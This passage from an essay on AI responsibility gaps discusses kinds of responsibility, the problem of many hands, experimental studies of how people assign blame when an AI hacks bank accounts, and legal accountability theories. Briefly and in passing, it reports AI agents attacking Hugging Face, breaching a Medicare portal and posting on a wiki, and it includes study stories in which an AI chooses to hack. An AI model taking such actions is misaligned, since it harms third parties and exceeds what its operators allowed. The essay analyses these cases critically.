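Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can have a gap.

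| Kind of responsibility | How a gap can arise | The toaster refund |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability, or deserving blame | Nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented the harm | There is a gap if everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | The people using a system cannot explain its actions to others | The manager can explain the decision to use the agent, but not the misreading |
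| Public accountability | A public body cannot explain a decision to citizens | There is no gap, because the shop is not a public body |
| Active responsibility, or the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals | People do not recognise the duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it | There is a gap if nobody thinks it is their job to prevent a repeat |

Unforeseen actions remain a problem even if people accept that some accidents are nobody's fault, because an organisation can still fail to explain its decisions or prevent the next accident. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the software that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. Even failures with an ordinary cause could have left claimants without an explanation.

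Blame also has practical uses. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who can routinely escape it have less reason to be careful, and that their victims are less likely to receive compensation. Compensation alone doesn't ensure care, because a rich company may find it cheaper to pay than to improve.

### When everyone contributed a little

Sometimes nobody seems responsible because many people each contributed a little and none enough to deserve much blame. This is the problem of many hands, which Bovens described in large organisations and Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in 1996. It is easy to confuse with Matthias's gap because in both cases an investigator finds no obvious culprit.

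The two cases can be told apart by imagining a single person with all the contributors' knowledge and powers. If that person would have been to blame, the problem was that knowledge and power were divided among many people. If even that person could not reasonably have prevented the harm, it is a case of Matthias's gap.

The losses at Knight Capital, which involved fixed-sequence software, were a problem of many hands. Different people had left the old function untested, missed a server and overlooked the warning emails. A single person who knew all of this would have stopped the program. The toaster refund is different, because even a person who knew everything the supplier, the manager and the customer knew would not have known how the agent would interpret the joke.

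An incident can involve both problems, as the Hugging Face attack did. Someone who had all the knowledge scattered across OpenAI could have tightened the agents' isolation, but perhaps could not have predicted which company the agents would attack.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies had gaps in blame long before learning machines existed. AI can make the problem of many hands worse by adding suppliers, data sources and software that is hard to explain. An organisation can reduce this problem by giving one person the job of collecting warnings and the power to act on them. The shop would still have needed a stricter limit or a confirmation step to prevent the toaster refund.

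### Whom people blame

Philosophers often appeal to what people find fair. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people judge a harmful outcome that involves an AI system. They recruited 50 people in the UK and the US for their first study and about 160 for each of four more. Participants read a short story in which money disappeared after someone hacked bank accounts. They rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the loss, deserved blame for it and could have foreseen it. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each party.

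The basic story resembles the manager's position with Version B. A user asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides on its own to do it by hacking. In other versions of the story, the researchers changed who chose the method or swapped the roles of the AI and the person. The table gives the average ratings, rounded to whole numbers.

| Story | AI: cause | Person: cause | AI: blame | Person: blame |
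|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person tells an AI to make money by hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| A person tells an AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| An AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |
| An AI tells a person to make money by hacking | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
| An AI tells a person to make money, and the person decides to hack | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

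Participants blamed the user much less when the AI chose the illegal method. But they gave an AI that decided to hack a blame rating of 74, compared with 94 for a person who made the same decision. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the person more in either role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see AI as less autonomous, and so less free to refuse an order.

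Another study added the AI's developer to the story. In one version the developer released the system despite knowing from tests that it could attack banks, and in the other the developer skipped the security tests. Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the AI had chosen the method, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

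In the last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the method, the user's average rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25 with this description, and the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing in both versions. The two versions were tested in separate studies with different participants, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall.

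That result is a good reason not to use such ratings to decide who is responsible, because a user doesn't become less blameworthy when someone draws a more detailed diagram of the software. Carro and Lagnado say that they describe people's judgements without recommending them. They also note that participants still held developers causally responsible. This doesn't count against a responsibility gap as Matthias describes it, because he says that blaming someone can be unjust, not that people won't do it. A survey can't settle whether the blame is just.

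The experiments are more useful for predicting disputes. Courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused an outcome, so they may see a manager as less responsible once a lawyer has described the supplier's part. These predictions are uncertain because participants judged a fictional crime in which the researchers spelled out everyone's contribution. A mistaken refund involves no criminal intent, and its causes are usually less clear.

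### The claim that nobody is accountable

Some writers describe a wider failure, in which an agent causes harm and nobody has to answer for it. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, identifies an "accountability gap" in the law. In German contract law, as she describes it, a software agent cannot be liable because it has no legal capacity to act. If its operator can show that they did not breach a contractual duty themselves, the other party bears the loss.

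Waltermann's example shows only that a victim can go without compensation, and she doesn't claim that this is unavoidable. She argues that people construct legal responsibility and can therefore extend it, even to AI systems and humans together.

Different people may design, own and run the parts of an agent, and the way the parts combine can change with each request. Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that there may therefore be no traceable causal connection between a decision and any particular human.

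Burgess's "Downstream Principle" still places responsibility on whoever accepts what another party offers, because the receiver could have refused it. When a model proposes a refund, the shop's software can accept or reject the proposal, and he gives the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility" for the agent. On this reasoning, the shop is responsible for the toaster refund even if nobody can trace the misreading to a person's decision.

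The principle is less convincing for consumers. Burgess gives end users the final responsibility for using the service at all, and says that terms and conditions can make them responsible for using it safely, but he admits that people often accept such terms with "half a thought". Someone who could have refused a service but could not judge its risks had little control over the outcome.

The incidents of 2026 don't support the idea of a general vacuum either. No single person decided that OpenAI's agent should break into the Australian Medicare portal, but the company still had to explain the breach to the government, which it did late. The agents' posts on the German wiki are a clearer failure of accountability, because outside researchers revealed them before OpenAI did. In both cases accountability suffered because the company withheld information, which it could also have done with fixed-sequence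 software.

If someone anonymously released an agent, left it running and could not be found, nobody could demand an explanation from them or impose consequences on them, even if the agent was predictable. An ordinary computer virus, which follows fixed steps, creates the same problem when its author is anonymous.
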